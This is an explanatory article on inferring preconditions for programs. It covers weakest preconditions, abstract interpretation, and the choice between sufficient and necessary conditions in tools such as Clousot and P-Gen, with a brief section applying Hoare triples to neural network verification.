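# Inferring preconditions for programs, and what carries over to neural networks

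## What a precondition is and what inferring one involves

A precondition is a condition on the inputs of a piece of code that must hold for the code to behave as required. A postcondition defines the required behavior by describing the result. For example, a square-root routine might have the precondition that its argument is not negative and the postcondition that its result, squared, equals the argument up to rounding. Few programs have such a neat mathematical description, and the most common postcondition is only that the run does not end in a runtime error, such as a division by zero or an attempt to read past the end of an array. Precondition inference is the task of automatically finding the precondition, given the code and the postcondition.

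The usual notation comes from Tony Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), which uses P {Q} R to mean that if P is true before the program Q starts, R will be true when it finishes. This is now written {P} C {Q}, where P is the precondition, C the code and Q the postcondition, and is called a Hoare triple. For example, {x ≥ 4} y := x − 3 {y ≥ 1} is true, where := assigns the value on its right to the variable on its left. Weakening the precondition to x ≥ 3 makes the triple false, because x = 3 gives y = 0. Hoare limited the claim to runs that finish, so every triple about a program that loops forever is true.

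Hoare already saw practical uses for preconditions. Whoever calls a subroutine needs to know the conditions for using it properly, and these are exactly its precondition. Once somebody has proved a triple for the subroutine, the proof of any program that calls it can use that triple as a lemma, and a programmer can later swap in a different subroutine that satisfies the same triple. In Design by Contract, programmers write the conditions down as they design each method (roughly, a subroutine). An analyser can then check a large program piece by piece: it assumes the precondition while checking a method's body, and checks the precondition wherever other code calls the method. But Cousot, Cousot and colleagues (2013), in *Automatic Inference of Necessary Preconditions*, observe that relatively few real-world methods have contracts good enough to prove them correct, which is why there is interest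 in inferring the missing ones. Kafle, Gange and colleagues (2018), in *Precondition Inference via Partitioning of Initial States*, add that inferred preconditions help with debugging, since a programmer can also use a condition that separates safe inputs from unsafe ones to see which inputs cause the error.

### Working backwards

Hoare credited the core of his treatment to Robert Floyd. In *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, Floyd (1967) attached a proposition to every connection in a flowchart and required, for each command, that if the proposition on the way in is true, the proposition on the way out is true as well. His rules work forwards, deriving the strongest statement that holds after a command from what holds before it.

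Inference works in the opposite direction, from a known postcondition to an unknown condition on the inputs. Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, showed how to calculate that condition. He wrote wp(S, R) for the weakest precondition of the code S with postcondition R, which is true of exactly those starting states from which S is certain to finish with R true. One condition is weaker than another if it admits more states, so the weakest precondition admits the most states possible while still guaranteeing that result. Unlike Hoare, Dijkstra counts an endless run as a failure.

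For code without loops, three rules are enough:

- For an assignment, wp(x := E, R) is R with E written in place of x. Whatever is to be true of x afterwards must already be true of E beforehand.
- For a sequence, wp(S1; S2, R) = wp(S1, wp(S2, R)). The calculation starts at the last statement and moves up.
- For a conditional, wp(if B then S1 else S2, R) = (B ⇒ wp(S1, R)) and (not B ⇒ wp(S2, R)), where ⇒ means "implies". If there is no else branch, S2 does nothing and wp(S2, R) is simply R.

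(Dijkstra's own conditional is more general. It allows any number of branches, several of which may be open at once, and it aborts if none is.)

One of his examples is a program that should put the larger of x and y into m. The postcondition is "m = x or m = y, and m ≥ x, and m ≥ y". The assignment m := x establishes this postcondition exactly when the postcondition holds with x written for m, which gives "x = x or x = y, and x ≥ x, and x ≥ y". Every part of that is always true except x ≥ y, so the precondition is x ≥ y.

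Now take a program with a bug in it, where x is an integer and the postcondition is that no runtime error occurs:

```
y := x − 3;
if y ≥ 1 then z := 10 / (y − 2)
```

Dijkstra's assignment rule assumes that the expression on the right has a value, but 10/(y − 2) has none when y = 2. The division therefore adds the condition y ≠ 2, and the calculation starts from that condition.

1. Just before the division, y ≠ 2 must hold.
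2. Before the conditional, the rule gives (y ≥ 1 ⇒ y ≠ 2) and (y < 1 ⇒ true). The right-hand part always holds, and the left-hand part fails only at y = 2, so the whole thing comes down to y ≠ 2 again.
3. Before the first assignment, writing x − 3 for y gives x − 3 ≠ 2, which is x ≠ 5.

So the weakest precondition is x ≠ 5. A few runs are consistent with this. With x = 5, the program sets y to 2, passes the test and divides by zero. With x = 4, it divides by −1, which causes no error, and with x = 3, it skips the division.

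The condition x ≥ 6 would also keep the program from crashing, but it needlessly excludes 4 and everything below it. It is a sufficient precondition, meaning that whenever it holds, the postcondition will hold too, though it may exclude good inputs. If a necessary precondition fails, the run is certain to go wrong, but some bad inputs may still satisfy it. Here x ≠ 5 is both sufficient and necessary. For harder programs, a tool often cannot infer a condition that is both, and researchers disagree about which kind it should infer.

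### Why no algorithm can do this for every program

The trouble starts with loops. Kafle and colleagues use this one, with a and b as integer inputs:

```
while a ≥ 1 do (a := a − 1; b := b − 1);
assert b ≥ 0
```

The assert stops the run with an error if b is negative. Dijkstra's rule for loops builds a sequence of conditions H0, H1, H2 and so on, where Hk holds for the states from which the loop ends within k iterations with the postcondition true. The weakest precondition is their union. Here H0 is "a ≤ 0 and b ≥ 0", H1 adds "a = 1 and b ≥ 1", H2 adds "a = 2 and b ≥ 2", and the sequence never ends. A person soon sees the pattern and writes the union in closed form as "either a ≤ 0 and b ≥ 0, or a ≥ 1 and b ≥ a", but the rule gives no method for finding that form.

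No algorithm can find the exact precondition for every program. Suppose one could always return the exact condition for "no runtime error" in a form that a caller can evaluate. Take any program S that reads no input and contains no errors, and put a division by zero after it. The division runs only if S halts, so no input is safe if S halts and every input is safe if S runs forever. Evaluating the condition would therefore determine whether S halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. (On Dijkstra's stricter reading the division is unnecessary, since wp(S, true) is true exactly when S halts.) The argument requires a form that a caller can evaluate because anyone can write down Dijkstra's infinite union for any loop, but it gives little help to a caller who wants to know whether b = 7 is acceptable.

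Practical methods therefore settle for a set of inputs known either to lie inside the true set (an under-approximation) or to contain it (an over-approximation). For the loop above, Kafle and colleagues' method finds one of each before it reaches the exact answer. Its under-approximation of the set of safe inputs is "b ≥ 0 and a ≤ 0", and its over-approximation is "b ≥ 0". In the picture below, each letter is one input.

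```
  b
  3 |  U  U  S  S  S  O
  2 |  U  U  S  S  O  O
  1 |  U  U  S  O  O  O
  0 |  U  U  O  O  O  O
 -1 |  .  .  .  .  .  .
    +------------------
      -1  0  1  2  3  4   a
```

The under-approximation consists of the points marked U. The true set of safe inputs is U and S together, and the over-approximation is U, S and O together. The under-approximation leaves out a = 2, b = 3, which is safe, and the over-approximation includes a = 2, b = 1, which ends with b = −1 and fails the assert. For a program like this, whose input fully determines its run, an under-approximation of the safe inputs is a sufficient precondition and an over-approximation is a necessary one. Kafle and colleagues remark that over-approximations are usually too weak in practice and under-approximations too strong to be useful.

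Taking the complement turns one kind of approximation into the other. If a tool over-approximates the inputs that lead to an error, every input outside that set is safe, so the complement under-approximates the safe inputs. Much precondition inference uses this method because program analysers are best at over-approximation.

### Intervals and widening

The general theory of such approximations is abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed in France in the 1970s. It analyses a program by replacing single values with simplified sets of values, chosen so that any error is in one known direction. *A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot, 2024) traces the idea to a 1973 summer school, where Radhia Cousot watched Dijkstra prove programs correct by inventing the conditions he needed. She wanted to compute the conditions instead, and began with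 intervals to make that feasible.

An interval records only the lowest and highest values a variable can take. In the division program, if x lies in [6, 10], then y lies in [3, 7] and y − 2 lies in [1, 5]. That last interval does not contain 0, so one short calculation shows that all five inputs are safe. If x is instead either 4 or 6, the smallest interval that holds both is [4, 6], which puts y − 2 in [−1, 1]. This interval contains 0, so the analyser issues a warning even though neither input causes an error. The false alarm comes from the value 5, which the interval includes although x is never 5. For the same reason, no single interval can express x ≠ 5. The best options are x ≤ 4 and x ≥ 6, each of which excludes half of the good inputs.

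The family of shapes that an analysis works with is its abstract domain. Intervals are one such domain and take little computation. Polyhedra, which are regions with flat faces and no dents, take more, but they can also relate one variable to another, as in b ≥ a. The safe set in the picture above is a single polyhedron, b ≥ 0 and b ≥ a. The unsafe set is harder to express because it needs an "or" (b < 0 or b < a). The inputs a = −2, b = −1 and a = 2, b = 1 both fail the assert, but the point halfway between them, a = 0, b = 0, is safe. Any interval box or polyhedron that contains the first two points also contains the third, so neither domain can express the unsafe set exactly unless the analysis keeps several shapes at once.

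Loops are again the hard part. Cousot's example is `i := 1; while i < m do i := i + 1`, where `m` is some large constant. Before the loop's test, `i` lies in [1, 1] at the start, in [1, 2] after one round, and in [1, 3] after two. Following this to the end takes as many rounds as the program does, and for other loops it would never finish. The Cousots' remedy was widening. When a bound keeps moving from round to round, the analysis moves it to its extreme value, here the largest integer the machine can hold. The interval [1, max] cannot grow further, so the analysis stops.

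This approach loses some precision. When the loop ends, the test i < m has failed, so the analysis shows only that i lies in [m, max], which is correct but vague. In this example, one more pass recovers the lost precision. The loop's body runs only when i < m, so i is at most m − 1 before each increment and at most m after it, which leaves i = m on exit. The Cousots called this kind of repair narrowing. It does not always succeed. Cousot attributes the unavoidable imprecision to Rice's theorem, which generalises Turing's result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute.

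Widening makes a set bigger. This is harmless for a set of values that might occur, but it can add unsafe inputs to a set that should contain only safe ones. A set of safe inputs therefore needs a dual widening, which under-approximates. Cousot and colleagues mention a very simple version that stops after k rounds. Applied to Dijkstra's series for the loop with a and b, it would return Hk and leave out every safe input that needs more than k rounds.

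### A neural network as a program

Albarghouthi (2021) writes that "neural networks are programs" in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, a textbook that applies program verification techniques to them. He describes a network as a graph whose nodes perform operations on real numbers. Affine nodes multiply their inputs by constants, add up the results and add one more constant. Other nodes apply an activation function, very often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(v) = max(0, v). The nodes usually form layers, with hidden layers between the inputs and the outputs. Training sets the constants, so no programmer chooses them individually.

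In code, a ReLU is the conditional `if v ≥ 0 then v else 0`. Neural networks also have no unbounded loops. Even a recurrent network runs exactly one step for each item of its input, so anyone who knows the input's length can unroll the network into a fixed sequence of steps. The halting argument therefore does not apply to neural networks.

Networks lack a full postcondition. Albarghouthi considers it unrealistic to try to prove that a network recognises cats correctly, because nobody can define the task mathematically. Verification therefore deals with narrower properties. In one of his examples, a network that steers an aircraft away from collisions should turn right if another aircraft approaches from the left. This property has the form of a Hoare triple, with a precondition on the sensor readings and a postcondition on the command. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*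 (2021) states the general problem as a triple of a precondition P, a network N and a condition Q on the output, and defines verification as deciding whether some input satisfies P while its output satisfies Q. To prove a postcondition, a user sets Q to its negation and checks that no such input exists. The problem is NP-complete, so an algorithm can always solve it, but no known algorithm is fast in every case. Inferring a precondition means finding P when N and Q are given.

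A network with two hidden neurons is small enough to work through by hand:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
y  = h1 + h2
```

Both inputs range over [−1, 1], so the possible inputs form a square. The postcondition is y ≥ 1. At x1 = 0.75, x2 = 0.25, the hidden values are h1 = 1 and h2 = 0.5, so y = 1.5 and the postcondition holds. At x1 = 0.25, x2 = 0.5, h1 = 0.75 and h2 = ReLU(−0.25) = 0, so y = 0.75 and the postcondition fails. The weakest precondition is the set of all points in the square where y ≥ 1, so its boundary crosses the line segment between these two points.

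## Deciding between a sufficient and a necessary precondition

For the division program, x ≠ 5 is both sufficient and necessary, so there is no need to choose. A choice is needed when a tool cannot find the exact condition and returns one that is too strong or too weak. It is also needed when the same input can lead to a good run one time and a bad run another. No condition can then be both sufficient and necessary, because a sufficient precondition must exclude that input and a necessary one must admit it.

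A program is nondeterministic when its behaviour depends on something besides its inputs, such as a random number, a keystroke or a reply from another computer. An analyser also has to treat a program as nondeterministic if the program calls code that the analyser cannot inspect, because the call might return anything.

For deterministic code, a precondition can be defined as both sufficient and necessary. *Program Structure Aware Precondition Generation* (2023) defines a precondition as a Boolean function that accepts all legal inputs and rejects all illegal ones, and *LLMs and Fuzzing in Tandem* (2025) reports weakest preconditions for deterministic Java programs. A neural network that always gives the same output for the same input also has such an exact precondition.

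### One input, several runs

Cousot and colleagues argue that automatic tools should infer necessary preconditions. One of their examples is a loop over an array, which in simplified form looks like this:

```
Example(a):                        (a is an array, not null)
  for i := 0 to a.Length do
      a[i] := f(a[i]);
      if NonDet() then return
```

The array's indices run from 0 to a.Length − 1, so the loop goes one step too far. NonDet returns true or false unpredictably. With three elements, the method finishes without error if any of the first three calls to NonDet returns true. Otherwise it tries to read a[3] and fails. So every non-empty array has both good and bad runs. An empty array fails at once, because a[0] does not exist.

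No array is certain to be safe, so the weakest precondition is "false", which forbids every call. The necessary precondition is a.Length > 0, which forbids only calls with an empty array, because those are bound to fail. Cousot and colleagues found the code behind this example in System.dll, one of the main libraries of Microsoft's .NET framework.

To make the difference exact, they divide the runs that start from a state s into three sets: E(s) for the bad runs, T(s) for the good runs that finish, and I(s) for the runs that never finish. They treat termination as a separate problem and assume that I(s) is empty. The two conditions are then:

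- weakest sufficient precondition: E(s) = ∅
- strongest necessary precondition: T(s) ≠ ∅ or E(s) = ∅

The strongest necessary precondition forbids as many states as possible without forbidding any that has a good run. The two formulas give the same answer in all cases but one:

| Runs from the state s | Weakest sufficient precondition | Strongest necessary precondition |
|---|---|---|
| Only good | admits s | admits s |
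| Only bad | excludes s | excludes s |
| Some good, some bad | excludes s | admits s |

*Sufficient Incorrectness Logic* (Ascari, Bruni and colleagues, 2023) uses a small program that has start states of all three types. The program picks x at random, then sets z to 42 if x is even and y is odd. Finishing with z = 42 counts as an error. If z starts at 42, every run is bad. If z starts at any other value, every run is good when y is even, and the outcome depends on x when y is odd. The weakest sufficient precondition is therefore "z ≠ 42 and y is even", and the strongest necessary one is "z ≠ 42".

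They also relate necessary preconditions to Hoare triples. For runs that terminate, P is necessary for the postcondition Q exactly when {not P} C {not Q} holds, meaning that every run of the program C that starts with P false ends with Q false. A tool can therefore find a necessary precondition by finding a condition that guarantees failure and negating it.

### The objection to sufficient preconditions

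A precondition puts a burden on callers, because the checker warns wherever it cannot prove that a call satisfies it. Cousot and colleagues consider sufficient preconditions an unfair burden. Nondeterminism is one reason, as the array example shows, but their objection also covers deterministic programs, because a tool that has to approximate may return a sufficient precondition much stronger than the weakest one.

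Their example is a method that adds up an array of 32-bit integers and asserts that the total is not negative. Totals that do not fit into 32 bits wrap around, as the programmer intends. The weakest precondition is that the wrapped total is at least 0, and checking this amounts to running the method. A tool might instead infer the precondition that every element is at least 0 and less than the largest 32-bit integer divided by the array's length. This guarantees that the assertion holds, but it rules out the array −2147483639, −2147483628, −10, whose total wraps around to 19. A caller who passes that array gets a warning despite making no mistake.

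Users of the group's own tool objected to such warnings. When an early version could not prove a check, it suggested the check as a precondition if the checked value had not changed since the start of the method. It ignored branches, so for a method that uses a pointer p only when x ≥ 0, it would have required a non-null p even from callers that pass a negative x. Professional programmers with no background in formal methods filed several bug reports that called these suggestions "wrong".

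I would not read those reports as a verdict on every sufficient precondition.

The condition "x < 0 or p is not null" is also sufficient, and it allows every good call. The programmers were rejecting a condition that forbade calls they knew worked. A tool that accepts any sufficient condition it can prove will produce many such conditions.

### How Clousot infers necessary preconditions

Cousot and colleagues built their inference into Clousot, also called cccheck, the static checker of Microsoft's Code Contracts tools for .NET. Clousot first proves as many checks as it can. The inference then tries to move each remaining check back to the start of the method. One of their test cases is the partition step of the sorting algorithm Quicksort, which moves the elements smaller than a chosen pivot to the left:

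```
Partition(array, left, right, pivotIndex):
  pivotValue := array[pivotIndex]
  swap array[pivotIndex] and array[right]
  storeIndex := left
  for i := left to right − 1 do
      if array[i] < pivotValue then
          swap array[i] and array[storeIndex]
          storeIndex := storeIndex + 1
  swap array[storeIndex] and array[right]
```

Clousot proves 20 checks in this method and issues 7 warnings. Three analyses are available for turning warnings into preconditions.

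**All-paths analysis** moves a check to the start if every path reaches it, its value hasn't changed since the start, and callers can see its variables. This handles five of the seven warnings: the array must not be null, and pivotIndex and right must both lie within the array's bounds (two checks each). Because every run makes the check with an unchanged value, the resulting precondition is always sufficient for that check.

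**Conditional-path analysis** also handles checks that only some runs reach. It pairs each check with the condition for reaching it and adjusts both while moving backwards through assignments and tests. In Partition, the loop reads array[i] only if left < right, and it may change storeIndex before the last line. The analysis infers "if left < right, then left ≥ 0" and "if left ≥ right, then left < array.Length". Adding these makes the preconditions sufficient for the whole method.

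Loops require the dual widening that stops after k rounds. The analysis applies it to the set of inputs that are certain to fail, and the precondition is the complement of that set. Stopping early can leave some failing inputs out of the set, so the precondition may allow them, but it never forbids a good input. For example, a loop might search an array for the number 3 and run off the end if there is none. The analysis infers that the array must not be empty, which is necessary but far from sufficient, since the exact condition is that some element equals 3.

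**Quantified analysis** infers conditions on all the elements of an array. In one example, a loop asserts that each message in an array is not null, uses it and then overwrites it with null. The analysis has to establish that the loop checks every element before changing it. It can then infer that no element may be null at the start.

### Passing preconditions to callers

When a method gets a new precondition, Clousot has to check it at every call to that method, so it puts the callers back in the queue and analyses them again. If it cannot prove the condition in a caller, it tries to move the condition to the start of that caller as well. Recursive methods could make this continue forever, with 0 < a leading to 1 < a and so on, so Clousot needs a limit on the number of rounds. Dropping a precondition when the limit is reached is safe, because the warning in the original method remains.

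Suppose a second method calls the method that takes x and p, passing 1 for x and its own argument for p. The condition "x < 0 or p is not null" becomes "1 < 0 or p is not null", which Clousot simplifies to "p is not null". If a third method passes null to the second, Clousot reports a definite error there, with the chain of calls that leads to it.

Clousot can drop a warning from the original method only if the necessary precondition is also sufficient. The precondition is certain to be sufficient if it comes from the all-paths analysis, or if it comes from the conditional-path analysis and there is no loop between the start of the method and the check. Otherwise, Clousot can check this by adding the precondition to the method and analysing it again. If the precondition is not known to be sufficient, Clousot passes it to the callers but keeps the warning.

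Some conditions cannot be imposed on callers because they concern an object's private fields. *Inference of Necessary Field Conditions with Abstract Interpretation* (Bouaziz, Logozzo and Fähndrich, 2012) imposes these on the constructors, the methods that create the object. In its example, a Person object has a job title, and the method BaseSalary fails if the title is null. If a programmer adds a constructor that leaves the title null, an older analysis issues its warning in BaseSalary, even though that method hasn't changed. The new analysis points to the constructor and gives the sequence of calls that causes the failure.

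The method reduced the number of unproven checks by 45 to 741 in each of the eight .NET libraries tested when it was restricted to fields that only constructors can set. It also found 11 definite violations. When applied to all fields, it added 3,401 unproven checks in one library because complicated conditions spread to many callers.

"Necessary" has a looser meaning for conditions on an object's fields. If an object violates such a condition, some sequence of calls will fail, but a program might never make those calls. Bouaziz and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions may look too strong for a class whose users must call an initialisation method first.

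### Results on .NET and the Facebook SDK

Cousot and colleagues tested Clousot on four .NET libraries with 53,464 methods and no existing contracts, and on the Facebook SDK for C#, which has 741 methods and contracts almost everywhere. They counted a method's preconditions as sufficient if all warnings inside the method disappeared when it was analyzed again.

| Code and analysis | Methods with warnings | Given a precondition | Precondition also sufficient | Sufficient, as share of methods with warnings | Sufficient, as share of methods given a precondition |
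|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .NET, all-paths | 19,602 | 9,462 | 4,814 | 25% | 51% |
| .NET, conditional-path | 20,430 | 12,992 | 5,489 | 27% | 42% |
| Facebook, all-paths | 283 | 170 | 137 | 48% | 81% |
| Facebook, conditional-path | 319 | 218 | 158 | 50% | 72% |

The last column is calculated from their counts. According to their abstract, the tool found preconditions for almost 64% of the methods with warnings, and these were sufficient in 27% of "these cases". The 27% is a share of all methods with warnings, not just those given a precondition. Among methods that received a precondition, the success rate was 42%.

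The conditional-path analysis found preconditions for many more methods than the all-paths analysis, but it left slightly fewer methods free of warnings (38,523 against 38,676 in the .NET libraries). Its more complicated conditions were harder to prove where the methods were called. It was also up to four times slower, and the all-paths analysis remained the default. The quantified analysis inferred only 88 preconditions in the .NET libraries and one in the Facebook SDK.

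Programmers did use the tool. The Visual Studio Marketplace page *Code Contracts for .NET* lists 240,909 installs. However, .NET 5 and later versions do not support code contracts, according to a Microsoft notice quoted in the Stack Overflow thread *how to properly use code contracts in net core*.

### What a necessary precondition leaves open

Satisfying a necessary precondition does not guarantee that a method will run without error. In the array example, a caller can pass a non-empty array, as required, and the method can still read past the array's end. After the conditional-path inference, 14,941 methods in the .NET libraries still had warnings. Some of these warnings were surely false alarms, but the inferred preconditions were not enough to tell which.

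It is also easy to satisfy the definition with a useless answer. The condition "true" is necessary for every program, just as "false" is always sufficient. Sometimes no better answer exists. Logozzo, Lahiri and colleagues (2014), in *Verification Modulo Versions*, give a pair of programs that mirror each other, where * is an unpredictable choice:

```
A:  y := g(); if * then assert y > 0
B:  y := g(); if * then assert y > 0 else assert false
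```

In program A, y > 0 is sufficient, but the only necessary condition on y is "true", because even a negative y causes no failure when the program skips the assert. In program B, y > 0 is necessary, but the only sufficient condition is "false". A tool that infers only necessary conditions therefore gives the programmer of A no useful condition, even though the programmer would be wise to ensure that y is positive.

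How much this matters depends on who or what makes the unpredictable choice. Cousot, Cousot and Logozzo (2011) first defined the problem in *Precondition Inference from Intermittent Assertions and Application to Contracts on Collections*. They discuss a program that sets x to a random number and asserts that x is 0, and they argue that a precondition should not reject it, because at least one run succeeds. But if the number is a uniformly random 32-bit integer, only about one run in four billion succeeds. If an attacker chooses the number, the existence of a successful run offers no protection, because the attacker can choose a value that makes the assertion fail.

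### Choosing by purpose

Necessary preconditions suit warnings about calls, since a call that violates one cannot finish without an error. They are useful at run time for the same reason. The slides for Cousot, Cousot and Logozzo's 2011 talk suggest checking them early and, if one is violated, switching on detailed tracing before the error happens.

A proof of safety needs a sufficient precondition, and so does a compiler. In a peephole optimisation, the compiler replaces a few instructions with faster ones, often under a condition that makes the replacement valid. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (2026) lists several tools that infer such conditions. The compiler misses some chances to speed up the code if the condition is stronger than needed, but it can produce wrong code if the condition is necessary but not sufficient.

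A programmer who is debugging wants to know which inputs can cause the error, even if only on some runs. These inputs are the complement of the weakest sufficient precondition. Ascari and colleagues developed a logic that under-approximates this set, so every input in the result can lead to the error. The complement of a necessary precondition would leave out the inputs that fail only on some runs.

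Both kinds of precondition are useful when a programmer changes existing code. Logozzo and colleagues infer conditions from the old version and assume them while analysing the new one. If the new version of program A subtracts 2 from y before the assert, the old sufficient condition, y > 0, no longer prevents the failure, so the change has introduced a regression. If the new version passes every check under a necessary condition of the old version, it is correct wherever the old one could have succeeded.

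The implementation uses necessary conditions, partly because good sufficient conditions are harder to compute. It cut the number of alarms by 72.6% on the three largest projects in the open-source ActorFx code.

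## Deriving a precondition backwards through the code

Good sufficient preconditions are hard to compute because standard analysers overestimate the set of good inputs, so they can include bad ones. In the division program, every integer except 5 is a good input. Suppose an analyser works backwards with intervals from the runs that finish without an error. These runs start from x ≤ 4 or x ≥ 6, and the smallest interval that contains both groups is the whole number line. The analyser therefore returns "true", which allows 5 and so doesn't prevent the crash.

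The analysis does better by starting from the crash, because the interval [5, 5] describes the bad inputs exactly. The safe inputs, every x except 5, don't form an interval, so a tool has to store them as a logical formula outside its abstract domain or keep only one side, either x ≤ 4 or x ≥ 6.

Loops make the same problem harder. An analyser can find the bad states by starting with those that fail at once, adding every state that can reach them in one step, and repeating until there is nothing new to add. The result is a least fixpoint. Or it can find the safe states by starting with every state that does not fail at once, removing each state that can step outside the set, and repeating until there is nothing more to remove, which gives a greatest fixpoint. The two sets are complements if computed exactly, but Piterman, Bakhirkin and Berdine (2014) observe in *Backward analysis via over-approximate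 abstraction and under-approximate subtraction* that both calculations are often difficult with approximation. The first method requires complementing the set of bad states to get the safe ones, and complementing a polyhedron is impractical. The second requires under-approximating a greatest fixpoint, and researchers have developed far fewer ways of doing that than of over-approximating a least one.

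### Combining forward facts with backward conditions

The following loop comes from Seghir and Kroening (2013), in *Counterexample-Guided Precondition Inference*. It copies the first n elements of an array b into an array a, whose length is len:

```
i := 0;
while i < n do
    assert i < len;
    a[i] := b[i];
    i := i + 1
```

Working backwards from the assert in the first round gives the condition "n ≤ 0 or len > 0". The second round adds "n ≤ 1 or len > 1", the third adds "n ≤ 2 or len > 2", and so on without end.

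In 2008, Yannick Moy proposed a way around this that combines weakest preconditions with a forward analysis. Worked by hand on the copy loop, the combination looks like this:

1. A forward analysis finds a fact that holds at the start of every round. Here it is i ≥ 0.
2. The backward rules move the assert to the start of the round, where it becomes "i < n ⇒ i < len".
3. The tool demands this for every value of i that the forward fact allows: for all i ≥ 0, i < n ⇒ i < len.
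4. Quantifier elimination, which rewrites a "for all" statement as an equivalent one without the variable, removes i. This leaves "n ≤ 0 or n ≤ len".

The resulting precondition is sufficient because the forward fact allows every value i takes, but it can be too strong because the fact may also allow values i never takes. If the loop went up in steps of 2, the call with n = 4 and len = 3 would be safe, since i would only be 0 and 2 inside the loop. But i ≥ 0 also allows i = 3, so the method would reject the call.

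Moy's conditions may contain an "or", which solves the problem with x ≠ 5. But Miné (2012) writes in *Inferring Sufficient Conditions with Backward Polyhedral Under-Approximations* that the alternatives correspond to paths through the code and that their number can grow arbitrarily large. Seghir and Kroening add that Moy's method cannot infer conditions on all the elements of an array.

### Shrinking a polyhedron with a lower widening

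Miné's own method needs neither an "or" nor a complement, and it handles nondeterministic programs. His example is this loop:

```
j := any value in [0, 10];
i := 0;
while i < 100 do
    i := i + 1;
    j := j + any value in [0, 1]
assert j ≤ 105
```

The value of j can reach 110, so the assert can fail. A necessary precondition can't rule out any starting value here, because each one has a run that passes, in which the loop adds 0 every time. But the loop adds at most 100, so the assert holds on every run that starts with j in [0, 5].

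The method computes a greatest fixpoint, and for that it needs a backward rule for each kind of statement:

- **Tests.** A state that fails a test never enters the branch behind it, so nothing in that branch can harm it. The exact rule therefore takes the condition for the branch and adds every state that fails the test. The resulting set often has a dent, which a polyhedron cannot have. Miné's rule approximates it from inside by dropping those faces of the polyhedron that cut off only states that fail the test.
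- **Branches.** Where the code splits, a state has to be safe on both sides, so the analysis intersects two polyhedra. The result is another polyhedron, and this step loses no precision. (A forward analysis has to form unions where branches meet, which is where much of its imprecision comes from.)
- **Random choices.** A state is safe before "j := j + any value in [0, 1]" only if every choice leads to a safe state. Since a polyhedron has no dents, checking the two extremes, j + 0 and j + 1, is enough.
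- **Complicated expressions.** If the analyser knows that Z lies in [0, 1], it can replace the product Y × Z by "Y times any value in [0, 1]". This over-approximates the expression, yet it errs on the right side, because a state now has to be safe for more outcomes than can really happen.

If the tool cannot analyze a statement, the empty set is always a valid precondition for that statement, and the tool can still find a useful precondition for the whole program. In the division program, using the empty set for the division means treating every state that reaches it as unsafe. States with y < 1 skip the division, so the tool still returns x ≤ 3, which is correct but excludes many good inputs.

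The calculation still needs a way to terminate when it reaches a loop. Ordinary widening on polyhedra drops the faces that move from one round to the next, which makes the shape grow, whereas Miné's lower widening drops the corners that move, which makes it shrink. Miné knew of no earlier practical lower widening for an infinite domain.

By hand, the calculation for his loop could run as follows, with the states at the loop's test drawn as points (i, j):

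1. A forward analysis gives 0 ≤ i ≤ 100 and 0 ≤ j ≤ i + 10. This is a polygon with the corners (0, 0), (0, 10), (100, 110) and (100, 0).
2. At i = 100 the loop ends and the assert requires j ≤ 105. Moving the top right corner down to (100, 105) leaves a polygon in which no state fails at once.
3. From (0, 10) the loop can step to (1, 11). The top edge of the new polygon is at only 10.95 there, so this step leaves the polygon and the corner (0, 10) is unstable. The other corners are stable, since (0, 0) steps to (1, 1) at most and the loop has ended at i = 100.
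4. The lower widening keeps the three stable corners, which form the triangle 0 ≤ j ≤ 1.05 × i. Every step from a point in this triangle ends in the triangle, so the calculation stops.

At i = 0 the triangle contains only j = 0, which is a sufficient precondition but a poor one. Miné's remedy is to give the widening a list of candidate corners, called thresholds, which a person or a heuristic has to propose. The widening restores any threshold that lies in both the old and the new shape. With (0, 5) on the list, the top edge becomes j = i + 5. Every step from below that edge also ends on or below it, and the precondition is j in [0, 5].

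Miné's prototype finds [0, 5] for this program. He called the construction preliminary and "essentially untried", and he evaluated it only on this loop and a bubble sort. Milanese and Miné (2023) returned to the idea in *Generation of Violation Witnesses by Under-Approximating Abstract Interpretation*, where they under-approximate Dijkstra's liberal precondition. Unlike wp, the liberal precondition does not count an endless run as a failure. *Under-approximating Memory Abstractions* extends the analysis to C programs with pointers and dynamic memory. This requires new versions of some operations on descriptions of memory, such as merging two of them, because the usual versions can over-approximate.

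### Refining from counterexamples

Seghir and Kroening's tool, P-Gen, is designed to find a condition that is both sufficient and necessary. It describes sets of inputs by combining yes-or-no tests such as n > 0, which it finds during the analysis. It keeps two over-approximations, one of the inputs that can fail and one of the inputs that can finish. If they do not overlap, both are exact, because every input that fails or finishes belongs to at least one of them.

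On the copy loop, P-Gen starts with the shortest failing path, which requires 0 < n and len ≤ 0. Following longer and longer paths would produce the endless list again. Instead, P-Gen combines the two inequalities into len < n, which is true on every failing path, however long. The two approximations are now:

- inputs that can fail: len < n
- inputs that can finish: len ≥ n or n ≤ 0

They overlap where n ≤ 0 and len < n. No real call lies in the overlap, because no real array has a negative length, but the formulas do not include that fact. P-Gen picks a failing path and a finishing path that seem to share a starting state in the overlap, and computes the exact precondition of each. The failing path requires n > 0, so it cannot start in the overlap. P-Gen adds n > 0 to the description of the failing inputs, which removes the overlap, and the resulting precondition is "n ≤ 0 or n ≤ len".

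If the two paths really do share a start, the program is nondeterministic. P-Gen then stops with a warning, because no exact condition exists.

The method can also find conditions on array elements. In a variant of the loop, copying continues until b[i] is 0, so the call is safe if b contains a 0 early enough. From a finishing path where b[0] ≠ 0 and b[1] = 0, P-Gen derives "some element from b[0] to b[1] is 0" and then extends the range to b[len]. Its final precondition is "b[0] = 0, or some element from b[0] to b[len] is 0".

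Seghir and Kroening report results for 17 routines: 12 based on the C string library, four from the compression program Bzip2 and the Xen hypervisor, and an example by Cousot, Cousot and Logozzo that requires every element of an array to be non-null. Eleven took less than three seconds each. The slowest, memchr, took 77 seconds because the tool chose unsuitable tests in the early rounds.

For the non-null example, P-Gen returned "every element is non-null, or the array's length is at most 0". Seghir and Kroening considered this weaker than the original paper's condition, which lacks the second half. The two are equivalent, since an empty array has no null elements.

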